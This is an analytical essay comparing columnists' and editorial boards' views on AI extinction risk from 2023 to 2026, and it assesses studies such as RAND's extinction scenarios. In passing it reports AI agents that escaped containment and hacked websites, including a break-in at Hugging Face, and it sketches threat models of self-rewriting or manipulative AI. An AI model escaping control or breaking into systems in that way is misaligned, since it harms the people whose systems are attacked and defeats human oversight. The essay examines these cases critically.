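Noonan said that the technology had no declared objective when the public began to notice it about four years earlier. That isn't quite right, because OpenAI had long said its mission was to make sure AGI benefited all of humanity. But that mission assumes somebody should build AGI, and Noonan was asking why anyone should. As an example of what could go wrong, she described an attack by AI agents on Chicago's electric grid that would take months to repair. That would be a catastrophe, though far short of extinction, and it is close to what Friedman had been worrying about since April.

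### The Journal's board and the Pope

In *Pope Leo's AI Manifesto* (2026), published around the beginning of June, the Wall Street Journal's editorial board responded to the Pope's encyclical on AI. The board welcomed his defence of human agency but thought he had mostly recited "the most pessimistic prophecies" and largely dismissed benefits such as cheaper and faster drug development. It compared his call for more regulation to those of Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It also objected to the suggestion that anyone relies "solely" on the free market, arguing that Western governments take as much as half of national income and regulate nearly every part of business.

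Noonan and the board both argue from the history of technology. The board says the spread of new technology has given more people access to information and raised living standards. Noonan associates the same decades with polarisation, addiction and damage to childhood. Both accounts are largely true, but they are weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because no earlier technology could pursue a goal of its own.

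Noonan and the editorial board disagree most plainly about government. The board objects to further regulation, so it is very unlikely to support a compulsory pause lasting years. Their disagreement about extinction is less clear, because calling that fear a pessimistic prophecy dismisses it without arguing that it's wrong. The editorial appeared a month before the Hugging Face break-in and three months before Coxon resigned, and a single editorial can't show how the board's thinking developed between 2023 and 2026.

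The Journal's columnists are not all more worried about AI than its editorial board. A column that Mint ran in India as *Anthropic isn't the end of man*, and that probably came from the Journal, mocks fears of extinction.

### Editorials after Coxon

Several other publications took conflicting institutional positions that autumn. Editors at the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, were scornful when Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. *Hey Dario* (2026) describes him as probably "the most annoying CEO in the country", and the full headline includes "Shut Up And Dribble", an insult first aimed at basketball players with political opinions.

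Three days later, an editorial for American readers took the opposite side. The Korea Times' *America needs responsible leadership on AI development. It has Trump instead* (2026) treats the warnings from Amodei, Coxon and Hinton as serious and attacks Trump for cancelling Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. It acknowledges that some people think fears of an AI apocalypse are overblown, but argues that cyberattacks, misinformation and lost jobs are reason enough to act.

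This editorial is careless with its facts. It attributes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent to Coxon, and says Hinton left Google "last year", when he left in 2023. It is also inconsistent about the companies, saying first that nothing stops the developers from slowing down themselves, and then that getting competing companies to agree on safeguards is one of the big challenges. But it shows that an editorial can express as much alarm as most columns.

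In October, the Korea Times published a more detailed editorial, *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), which says that extinction is "far from an expert consensus" and cites three large reviews of the field, including one by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It adds that newer models often do better than older ones on safety tests, and that the recent incidents with rogue agents came from poor oversight and engineering flaws that known security practices can fix.

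The absence of a consensus is weaker reassurance than the editorial suggests. If half of all experts put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and the rest put it at zero, there would be no consensus, but most people would refuse to board an aeroplane with those odds. The claim about engineering flaws is better supported and roughly matches what Jensen Huang told Klein. But OpenAI already knew about isolating and monitoring agents before the break-in, and more advice will not fix a company's repeated failure to follow practices it knows are right. The September column in Mint mentions at least four more incidents, previously unreported, in which OpenAI's agents had hacked into websites.

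The Korea Times editorial asks Congress to require companies to confidentially report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, to clarify who is liable when AI harms third parties, and to fund alignment research and tests of high-risk models. It also welcomes the voluntary controls that AI executives had just agreed to at the White House.

The Indian Express's September editorial *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* answers its headline with "Get in line". It argues that doomsday is passé, since people already live with nuclear weapons, heat waves and melting glaciers, and still "binge watch and chill". It says that, like a smoker who knows what cigarettes do, they will probably ask AI how to survive the machine apocalypse.

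The joke is about the public, not Coxon. The editorial grants that AI "could well destroy humanity" and accuses the companies of gambling, but its irony lets the newspaper avoid saying how likely extinction is or what anyone should do. The joke is a shrewd observation about people, and it may explain why the subject faded so quickly after 2023. It is less useful as a guide to the risk, because several dangers can be present at once, and a world with nuclear weapons has more reason to worry about AI agents that break into computers.

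| Text | Is extinction credible? | Should development slow? | Should government act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noonan, spring 2023 | Yes, as a possibility | Yes, stop for a few years | Yes, through a world congress |
| Column in Mint, September 2026 | Yes | Sell only what is proved safe | Yes, but frameworks may be theatre |
| The Wall Street Journal board, June 2026 | Dismissive of "pessimistic prophecies" | Stresses the benefits of AI | Against more regulation |
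| Editorial in The Korea Times, September 2026 | Takes the warnings seriously | Yes, and companies could start themselves | Yes, and blames Trump for failing to |
| Editorial in The Korea Times, October 2026 | No expert consensus that it is | Prudence instead of panic | Yes, on disclosure, liability and testing |
| The Indian Express, September 2026 | Yes, ironically | Makes no demand | Makes no demand |

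### The Times and the Post

The columnists at The New York Times disagree too much to have a single position that could be compared with the editorial board's. Friedman wants a slowdown, Klein now worries most about products that work as intended, and Douthat offers no remedy. Any firm editorial on extinction would agree with some of them and contradict others, so their columns don't show what the board thinks.

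In February 2025 Jeff Bezos, who owns The Washington Post, told its staff that the opinion section would defend personal liberties and free markets every day and leave opposing views to other publications. The opinion editor, David Shipley, resigned. Bezos's formula closely resembles the Journal's, but the Journal has let a columnist demand a halt to AI, one of the country's most valuable industries. A Post columnist making the same demand would presumably have to present it as a defence of liberty.

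Even strict believers in free markets usually accept laws against poisoning a river, because the people downstream never agreed to it, and nobody has agreed to a risk of extinction either. So the instruction doesn't commit the Post to any view of how dangerous AI is. It does make some remedies awkward to recommend, and people who dislike every remedy for a problem are often tempted to conclude that the problem is small. Bezos also has a financial interest, since he founded Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. That is a reason to read a Post editorial on AI regulation carefully, but it doesn't show that he would interfere with one.

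### Why a board is slower to be frightened

An editorial board has to agree before it can publish. Suppose one member thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 per cent, another thinks it is close to zero and the rest have no idea. They are unlikely to agree on a paragraph about extinction, but they might all support a law that makes companies report dangerous incidents. Their editorial will be mostly about the law, and readers may conclude that the board isn't worried.

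A columnist has only her own judgement to consult, and can rely on things that an editorial board would find hard to vote on. Noonan wrote in 2023 that anyone with a moral imagination was afraid of AI and should be. Friedman made a similar appeal in September 2026, when he said that the worst disasters he had covered, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Covid, shared a failure of imagination. Experts had prepared for such things in theory, but few had pictured them happening. He is probably right about those two disasters. But people also imagine disasters that never come, so being able to imagine one is a better reason to investigate it than to believe it will happen.

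Editorial boards also try to stay consistent with their past positions. A page that has argued against regulation for decades will find it hard to make an exception for one industry, and its readers would want to know why. Noonan is consistent with a different kind of conservatism, held by people who distrust ambition and worry about what new things do to families and customs. Her quarrel with RealClearMarkets would have made sense to conservatives long before AI. The gap between her and the Journal's board therefore comes partly from an old argument on the American right, and a columnist at a left-wing paper might agree with the board there much more.

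Finally, readers expect an editorial to recommend something. If a board said that AI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, almost any measure short of stopping it would look feeble, so a board that isn't prepared to demand a halt has a reason to say less about the danger. Noonan could write "slow this thing down" without endorsing a particular bill. An editorial can avoid making a recommendation, as The Indian Express did, though it relied on a joke to do so.

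The gap reflects some real disagreement. The October editorial addressed the extinction scenarios directly and called them unconvincing, while Noonan proposed a pause of several years, a more drastic policy than any in these editorials. At the Journal, the gap is partly a difference of subject, because the editorial was mainly about the Pope's economics. Boards write about laws and columnists write about possibilities, so the two could sound different even if they agreed completely.

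Noonan and the October editorial differ partly in tone. Her distrust of the companies is a good argument for the compulsory disclosure that the editorial recommends, and a reader could support both. But they disagree about the burden of proof. Noonan would have the companies stop until somebody shows that it is safe to continue, while the editorial would let them continue and require them to report whatever goes wrong. A pause like hers would have prevented OpenAI from training the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The editorial's rules would have allowed the training but required stronger containment and a report to the government when the agents escaped.

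## British columnists after the Bletchley Park summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The British writers who took up the subject included a philosopher at a weekly magazine, a historian with a newsletter and a former foreign secretary. None of the three wrote about extinction as often as Klein or Friedman.

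### Freedland's remedies

Five months before the summit, the Guardian columnist Jonathan Freedland argued in *The chilling battle with AI* that AI was cause for alarm, and listed steps governments could take. He worried that AI systems could develop their own goals and kill people who got in the way.

Freedland admitted that this sounded like Hollywood and borrowed an example from Yudkowsky. Laboratories already make proteins to order from DNA sequences that customers email them, so an AI with only an internet connection might get them to build living things. The example leaves out the considerable work needed to get from a protein to an organism that can spread and kill. The order is also a possible point of intervention, since a laboratory can check it and refuse it.

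Besides a pause, Freedland suggested limiting the computing power and data that companies use for training. Governments could also keep biotechnology, nuclear know-how and personal details out of the training data, make companies more open, and require every bot to identify itself as one. Identifying bots may protect people from fraud, but the bots could still be dangerous in the way he feared. Limits on computing power would do more, because the largest training runs need many thousands of chips. But a British limit would have little effect on companies that train their models in the United States.

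Freedland didn't want his readers to become fatalistic. He wrote that ethics laws had stopped scientists from cloning humans and that governments had brought chemical weapons under control. He also quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who said that after 1945 people "reshaped the entire international order" to control nuclear weapons.

### John Gray and a Bletchley codebreaker

John Gray, a political philosopher known for his doubts about human progress, is more inclined to fatalism. In August 2023 the New Statesman (2023), a weekly magazine, published his essay on the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked at Bletchley Park during the war. At first, Good expected highly intelligent machines to solve the problems they caused. For example, if they put people out of work, they would devise policies to deal with unemployment.

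Good later changed his mind. In Gray's account, machines that could copy and improve themselves would rewrite their own programs and weaken or get around any rule that kept them friendly. They might then destroy humanity by accident and not care.

This argument needs another step. A machine that really wanted to protect people would have a reason not to rewrite that part of itself, much as a loving parent would refuse a pill that removed the love. Good's fear is more convincing if friendliness only restricted a machine that wanted something else, or if the machine made a mistake when designing its successor. Engineers can't yet rule out either possibility.

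By April 2026, Gray was describing the loss of control as already happening. In *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* (Gray, 2026), he wrote that AI systems were "fast passing the point where humans can understand or control them". He compared them to the aliens in the 1972 Soviet novel *Roadside Picnic*, who stop on Earth for two days, show no interest in humans and leave behind what may be litter. He feared a superintelligence just as indifferent to the species that invented it.

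Gray was kinder to Demis Hassabis than to the "prophets of Silicon Valley", because Hassabis seemed to want knowledge more than money or power. Gray may have judged him fairly, but if Good was right, an inventor's motives stop mattering once the machine can rewrite itself.

### Whether a disaster would help

Timothy Garton Ash, a historian who has long written for The Guardian, was less confident than Freedland that people would control AI as they had controlled the bomb. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, an August 2026 newsletter written from Silicon Valley, Garton Ash (2026) reported that people there expected recursive self-improvement within a couple of years. He cited the view in a paper from Chatham House, a British think tank, that global coordination would require a major crisis. He thought this was too optimistic and feared that even "an AI Hiroshima" would not bring people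 together.

The history of nuclear weapons mostly supports him. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature only in 1968, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides again. So the reshaping Harari described took more than two decades. Governments will have less time than that if AI develops as fast as Garton Ash's hosts expected.

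Garton Ash had no idea how likely extinction was but was sure that the chance of some AI disaster was over 90 per cent. That forecast is fairly safe because, as he said, the range of possible disasters is enormous. He also quoted a riskier forecast from Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, who expected a "very significant event" affecting critical infrastructure within four to six months.

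He reported that Geoffrey Hinton put the probability of extinction at 50 per cent, "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number". Gray had credited Hinton with an estimate of 10 to 20 per cent within a few decades, and Klein had quoted 10 per cent to Jensen Huang as Hinton's estimate. Columnists can therefore choose among several estimates from Hinton. He is most candid about the 50 per cent figure, because he openly says it reflects his ignorance.

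The New York Times's editorial board was more hopeful, arguing in September 2026 from the same postwar history that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". Sasha Mudd replied in Prospect, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, that the board had skipped the hard part, which is recognising that a promising invention is dangerous enough to restrain. To explain the difficulty, she drew on Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote after Hiroshima about a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. A photographer can show a ruined city but not the extinction of humanity. The cured diseases and endless abundance that AI's promoters describe are much easier to picture.

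Emma Brockes, a Guardian columnist, thought the greatest danger was a failure of imagination. She told ChatGPT she was worried about entering the "permanent underclass", and it reassured her that people's paths in life are fluid. She found the answer sweet and witless. She thought a person who knows AI only through such exchanges would struggle to imagine what a government or an army might do with it.

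Both writers explain well why voters pay so little attention. But the photographs of Hiroshima did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building thousands of bombs. Their leaders could imagine a nuclear war, and each feared being the weaker side in one.

### William Hague

The University of Oxford's *Hague speaks on global security* describes William Hague as the university's chancellor, a Times columnist, a former leader of the Conservative Party and foreign secretary from 2010 to 2014. He left the House of Commons in 2015, so by the time of the summit he had no authority over ministers, though he could still influence them in ways other than writing.

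In June 2023 Hague and Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, published a joint report on AI. According to The Guardian's *AI could be most substantial policy challenge ever, say Blair and Hague* (2023), the report found the British state poorly prepared for the radical changes AI could bring. James Phillips, one of the report's lead authors and a former adviser to the prime minister, later took the threat of extinction seriously in public, discussing it with Yudkowsky for The Spectator. In the transcript, *Should we fear AI?*, they start from the difficulty that superintelligence sounds abstract and a computer that wins at Go doesn't sound dangerous.

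Hague's own remarks that year were about more immediate problems. On the day Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit, Hague told an education conference that the government should "speed up and scale up" AI in schools, The Independent reported. In the week of the summit, he wrote in The Times about how AI could foster extremism. Gina Neff, a Cambridge professor, replied in a letter to the paper that deleting personal data would not be enough to keep people safe and that AI needed a system-wide approach (summarised in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Letter in The Times*, 2023).

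Blair and Hague (2025) supported the government's AI Action Plan in a joint article in The Times in January 2025. They wanted ministers to fund projects quickly without the usual Treasury business cases, and the prime minister to back the plan when it conflicted with other departments' priorities. One reason they gave for urgency was the risk of falling behind other countries.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, had written the plan. In June 2023, while advising Sunak, he had warned that within two years AI could be capable of enabling advances that "kill many humans". That was a forecast about capability, so the absence of such deaths by June 2025 doesn't refute it. But it is striking that the same man gave an official warning in 2023 and wrote a programme for rapid adoption in 2025.

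The two positions are compatible. Officials who use AI every day will understand it better than officials who only read about it, and will probably regulate it better. However, Blair and Hague wanted to remove the business case, which is one of the few points at which somebody has to write down what could go wrong. Hague had shifted his emphasis from the state's lack of preparation for AI to its slowness in adopting it. He still talked about control in The Times' podcast *William Hague talks to AI expert Azeem Azhar*, where he and Azhar discussed how to control a technology that would make the world unrecognisable within five years.

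### Writers who rejected the alarm

Between June 2023 and March 2024, Kenan Malik wrote three Observer columns against the fear of extinction from AI. *Moral outsourcing from humans to machines* (Malik, 2023) began with Randal Quran Reid, a young black man whom police arrested near Atlanta for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. He spent six days in jail because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. According to Malik's headline, "fantasy fears" were obscuring such abuses.

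The case illustrates what he calls moral outsourcing, in which people blame a machine for their own decisions. The software suggested a name, but police officers asked for a warrant without checking whether Reid had been in the state. Better procedures would have prevented his arrest even if the software had been no better. The case doesn't show that worrying about extinction causes wrongful arrests, or that anyone has to choose between the two problems. A law that held people responsible for what their AI systems do would help with both.

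That November, OpenAI's board sacked Sam Altman and then rehired him within days. Malik compared the affair to *Fawlty Towers*, and argued in *Artificial intelligence and human exploitation* (2023) that people should worry about whoever controls AI. The episode supports his argument, since OpenAI's board existed partly to restrain the company and failed when it tried to remove the chief executive. But it should also worry anyone who fears extinction, because a company that can't govern itself can't be relied on to keep a dangerous machine under control.

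Malik's headline in March 2024 accused the technology companies of inciting existential fears to evade scrutiny. In *Fear of democracy as fear of technology* (2024), he discussed H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. Wells imagined a war fought with atomic bombs and a world government that finally brings peace. That government is a useful warning for people who want a global authority over AI, since voters might have little say in who runs it. But the novel is an awkward example for Malik, who calls existential fears fantasies. Leo Szilard, Amodei's hero, read it shortly before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and atomic bombs destroyed two cities 31 years after it was published.

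The science writer Philip Ball objected to the people giving the warnings. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), published the week after Coxon's resignation, he argued that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect, he called the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry itself had imposed.

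Emily Bender made a similar complaint about insiders, and it is a fair one. Ball's claim about where the story came from is weaker, because Good worked on it decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and had no AI product to sell. The companies have made the story more prominent, but people outside the industry would still have to answer Good's argument if every AI executive stopped talking about it.

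A writer for the website UnHerd (2026) thought that even a superintelligence was unlikely to wipe out a species that had survived plagues, famines, volcanoes, ice ages and nuclear bombs. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, so the chance of a natural disaster killing all of them in any one century must be very small. That record is much weaker evidence about new technologies. People have lived with nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and a superintelligence, unlike a volcano, might adapt to people's efforts to survive.

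The Spectator has published both sides. *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls p(doom) a "pseudo-scientific" way of expressing the strength of a belief. A piece in The Spectator Australia in early September 2026 compared London to the city in February 2020, when the pubs were full and a pandemic was on its way. Its writer complained that newspapers gave more space to a three-week heatwave than to a technology whose builders put the odds of catastrophe at one in four. Editors can't allot space by expected deaths when the probability is an executive's guess, and readers have good reasons to want news of a heatwave during one. But the complaint that the press was ignoring the subject was fair when it appeared, though it was out of date within the week, after Coxon resigned.

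### D'Ancona on Anthropic

Ball's attack appeared in The New World, a weekly formerly called The New European. In November 2026 it ran a long essay, *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, in which Matthew d'Ancona (2026) accused the company of bringing an AI apocalypse closer while claiming to prevent one. He agreed with Ball that people should distrust the industry, but feared that Anthropic might help cause an apocalypse that Ball considered a fantasy.

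D'Ancona begins with Anthropic's first day on the stock market, 19 November, which he calls the biggest flotation in history. Investors had paid $83 a share, and trading opened at $111.50. That price valued the company at more than $2 trillion, less than six years after its founders left OpenAI. On paper, the seven founders were worth an average of $26.7 billion each and the 5,300 employees an average of $59 million.

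He then gives the arguments in Anthropic's favour. The founders had pledged to give 80 per cent of their shares to good causes, and employees had pledged 50 per cent. With the company's own contributions, the total came to $390 billion at the opening price. In autumn 2025 Anthropic had risked a $200 million deal with the Pentagon by refusing to let the military use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Dario Amodei would not allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or in the mass surveillance of Americans. The government declared the company a supply chain risk, and Trump called it "woke". In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public.

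D'Ancona rejects outright the idea that the flotation rewarded the good guys for their principles. He sees Anthropic as an example of hubris passing for morality and of "how far you can get if you flood the zone with virtue". He blames old institutions that can't keep up with new technology and "brilliant but feckless" young people with enormous power.

A company can warn of a disaster and still hasten it. If it sells shares, it can buy more chips, and its rivals have to raise money to keep up. Employees with fortunes in its stock also have a reason to oppose a slowdown, even if their fears are sincere. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh other aims against profit and don't have to race, but its share price could still fall if it paused.

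The pledges may make this problem worse. Charities that expect a share of $390 billion will lose money if governments restrict Anthropic, and some of them might otherwise argue for restrictions. The total is also only as reliable as one morning's share price, and d'Ancona says the next day went less smoothly.

The row with the Pentagon is harder to interpret than he suggests. OpenAI took the business that Anthropic refused, which supports Anthropic's claim that if it stops, somebody less cautious will carry on. Yet Anthropic refused, evidently because it thought some things were wrong even if a rival would do them. The company would need to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to building superintelligence. It could answer that staying at the front lets it influence how others build AI, while helping with mass surveillance wouldn't improve anyone's conduct. That answer is coherent,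 but it depends on rivals following Anthropic's example, and OpenAI didn't do so with the Pentagon.

D'Ancona notes that the row greatly improved Anthropic's image and that Claude went to the top of the app charts. What Anthropic did was still good even though it proved profitable, and the company couldn't have known in advance that users would reward it. He also says the decision about Mythos improved the company's reputation, whereas Friedman insisted that it was not a publicity stunt. Both could be right, because a company may hold back a dangerous product and also be glad of the praise.

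The word "cult" fits least well. Cults usually punish members who criticise them in public, but Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning and kept his job. A workplace whose employees say such things and keep working there may be stranger than a cult. It also supports d'Ancona's main charge better, because Hubinger's colleagues can't claim they weren't warned.

### A country that imports its AI

Britain has no independent company to rival OpenAI or Anthropic. DeepMind started in London, but Google owns it. In *The silent coup*, a New Statesman report based on dozens of interviews, Will Dunn (2026) found that a language model had already written text that ended up in an act of Parliament. Officials were using AI to draft emails and summarise briefings for ministers, and the Bank of England was using machine learning to inform interest rate decisions. Dunn asked almost everyone he interviewed whether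 it was paranoid to think that Britain was handing power to models built in the United States and China, and even the optimists thought the argument was reasonable.

This gives Klein's button a different meaning in Britain. He asked Americans to imagine depending on a more advanced country whose science they could no longer follow. British readers already depend on foreign AI, and some may doubt that control by an American company is much better than control by a machine.

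A country in this position might be expected to want international rules more than the United States does, and British politicians and campaigners have asked for them. Richard Hermer, in *When AI is subject to less regulation than your fridge*, wrote after two years as attorney general that the matter could not be left to "China, the US and big tech". A former defence secretary, writing for the defence think tank RUSI, warned that building superintelligence would mean giving control of the most powerful weapon ever to the weapon itself. Lord Hunt argued in Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that even the leading military powers would risk losing control of their own forces, so they too had an interest in an agreement.

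The columnists don't show the same pattern. Freedland praised the nuclear precedent, but a single government could carry out most of his remedies. Garton Ash doubted that international coordination would come even after a disaster. Among the Americans, Noonan proposed a world congress and Friedman spent years on a plan for joint rules with China. These are too few writers to compare two countries' newspapers, and a proper comparison would have to include technology columnists such as John Thornhill at the Financial Times and Andrew Orlowski at The Telegraph. But their columns are no evidence that British columnists call for international rules more often.

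Britain has its own source of evidence in the AI Security Institute, which the government set up as the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit and renamed in 2025. It tests leading models and has none of its own to sell, so a columnist who distrusts both the companies and the people who resign from them can consult its results. However, companies let it test their models voluntarily, and a company with something to hide could stop.

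Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in the week that Coxon resigned. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. Andrea Miotti, writing on the group's behalf in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* for the broadcaster LBC, says the bill would ban the technology in Britain and require the government to lead efforts towards a worldwide ban. The domestic ban would bind Google DeepMind's researchers in London, but Google could move the work to California. The duty to seek a treaty might therefore matter more, although a government could fulfil it by asking Washington and Beijing for one, even if both refused.

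## Columnists who rejected the extinction argument

Philip Ball blames the AI industry for imposing the story of human extinction on everyone else. Many American columnists who reject the extinction argument share his distrust of the companies, but most of their reasons for rejecting it don't depend on whether AI executives are honest.

### Humans and their machines

At the end of September 2026, Michael Hiltzik argued in the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Hiltzik, 2026) that the AI agents then in the news had never escaped human control. He wrote that OpenAI, wanting to see what would happen, had switched off the safeguards that would have kept its agents out of Hugging Face, and that other hacks had followed when managers left AI systems running unattended. He quoted Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who has followed AI for more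 than 40 years and thinks words like "reasoning" and "understanding" mislead people about what computers do. She blamed the Hugging Face break-in on the people who had failed to build a safe test.

Hiltzik is persuasive about who was at fault, but that doesn't settle how dangerous the machines are. Human negligence is also part of the extinction argument, in which companies build systems they can't control because they are afraid of falling behind. To answer that argument, Hiltzik needs his further claim that people can control AI "if they bother to do so". The claim is probably true of today's agents, but it is less reassuring about systems more capable than their supervisors, and by his own account the supervisors hadn't made the effort.

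Hiltzik also writes that nothing AI does "happens entirely on its own". The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) describes a case that challenges this claim. In July a small Russian drone attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Human operators sent it there, but an onboard chip chose the final target, apparently some propane tanks, and the explosion killed three civilians. People will have launched every AI system, including any that goes on to kill everyone, so replying that people launched the drone would not help anyone tell a safe machine from a dangerous one.

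His best example is the American bombing of a primary school at the start of the Iran war, which killed as many as 180 people, most of them girls. The military relied on AI to identify the school as a target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions, but that AI could reduce hours of work to seconds. Common Dreams' *Apologies to Caligula*, another column about the bombing, cites a Bloomberg report that planners were rushing to identify about 1,000 targets in the first hours of the war and had little time to check the list. Officers who don't have time to examine targets before approving them have much less control over the decision, even though they still have the authority to make it.

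Earlier that month, Hiltzik's own newspaper, the Los Angeles Times, had quoted a similar warning in a news explainer, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). David Krueger of the nonprofit Evitable said that as AI automates more of society, "we are handing over more and more power to it". The bombing supports Klein's fear of a gradual loss of control at least as well as it supports Hiltzik's advice to watch the humans.

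### What RAND found

Hiltzik relied heavily on Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND. In 2025 Vermeer published a study with an engineer and a mathematician on whether AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would try. Vermeer explains in his Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it by examining scenarios involving nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate.

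The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, because survivors could move towards the poles.

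The team's findings on pathogens and industrial gases were less comforting. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone if the AI could reach communities that had isolated themselves. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the Earth uninhabitable for humans.

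Vermeer says none of this could happen by accident. The AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary weapons or factories, both persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating after the people who maintained it had died. But the team considered it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four abilities, "perhaps even unintentionally".

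Hiltzik's summary makes the study sound more dismissive than it is. He says the researchers acknowledged that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but thought they probably should be ruled out. Vermeer himself addresses whether AI will one day kill everyone and writes, "It is not absurd to say it could."

The study is also much more reassuring about extinction than about catastrophe. A plague that left 800,000 survivors would not meet its standard for extinction, even though it would kill more than eight billion people. The hypothesis was also easy to defend, since hardly any scenario involving a future technology is conclusive. The team studied dangers that people already know about, whereas those who fear superintelligence expect it to discover others. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to that kind of reasoning in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger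 the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they don't become religious arguments.

The experts in the Scripps report disagree most concretely about disease. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a scientist into making and releasing a virus, because scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares the task to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model. The sequence, the temperature and the order of the steps all have to be right. Otherwise, he says, drug design would be very easy. His objection is strong against any plan that has to work the first time, but weaker if the AI can keep directing a competent laboratory after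 failed attempts, since companies eventually find drugs that way.

Vermeer opposes shutting AI down, arguing that this makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* criticizes his recommendations for discouraging a precautionary pause. His reasoning does seem hasty, since people who care a great deal about the benefits might still accept a delay to avoid losing them permanently to extinction. His other proposals include fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics, which would help whether the threat came from an AI or from people.

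### Guesses in the form of numbers

Vermeer calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" that people present as quantitative forecasts. Tim Harford, an economist and Financial Times columnist, made a similar complaint in October in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026). The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting more accountable by having people define an outcome, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that this method is unsatisfactory when the outcome is human extinction.

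Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that partly avoids this problem. AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters of many sizes, beginning with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Researchers can observe the smaller disasters and may learn something from them about the larger ones. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050.

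Other forecasts vary widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites nine expert forecasters who in 2023 gave a 30.5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200. A larger group of people with good forecasting records and other experts gave a 0.38 per cent chance of AI causing extinction by the end of this century. The two forecasts cover different events and periods, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper that predictions are guesses, not facts, and writes in her book that they are all over the place "because we are clueless".

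In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and his co-author also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they can examine, and that stating an expert's intuition as a percentage doesn't provide one. They write that if they announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for their evidence.

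This is a good reason not to base a law on Hubinger's estimate, but someone who rejects every estimate has no grounds for assuming the risk is zero either. Even a 1 per cent chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of ten million lives, so the low forecasts that Harford quotes could still justify considerable spending. Governments already prepare for wars whose probability nobody can calculate, and they defend the cost by describing what an enemy can do. They could defend AI rules the same way, with test results and incident reports.

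### The distraction hypothesis

Natasha Lennard's *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept, 2026) argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. Hiltzik also thinks warnings of extinction distract people from environmental damage and lost jobs. Harford worries that they draw attention away from other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

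Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

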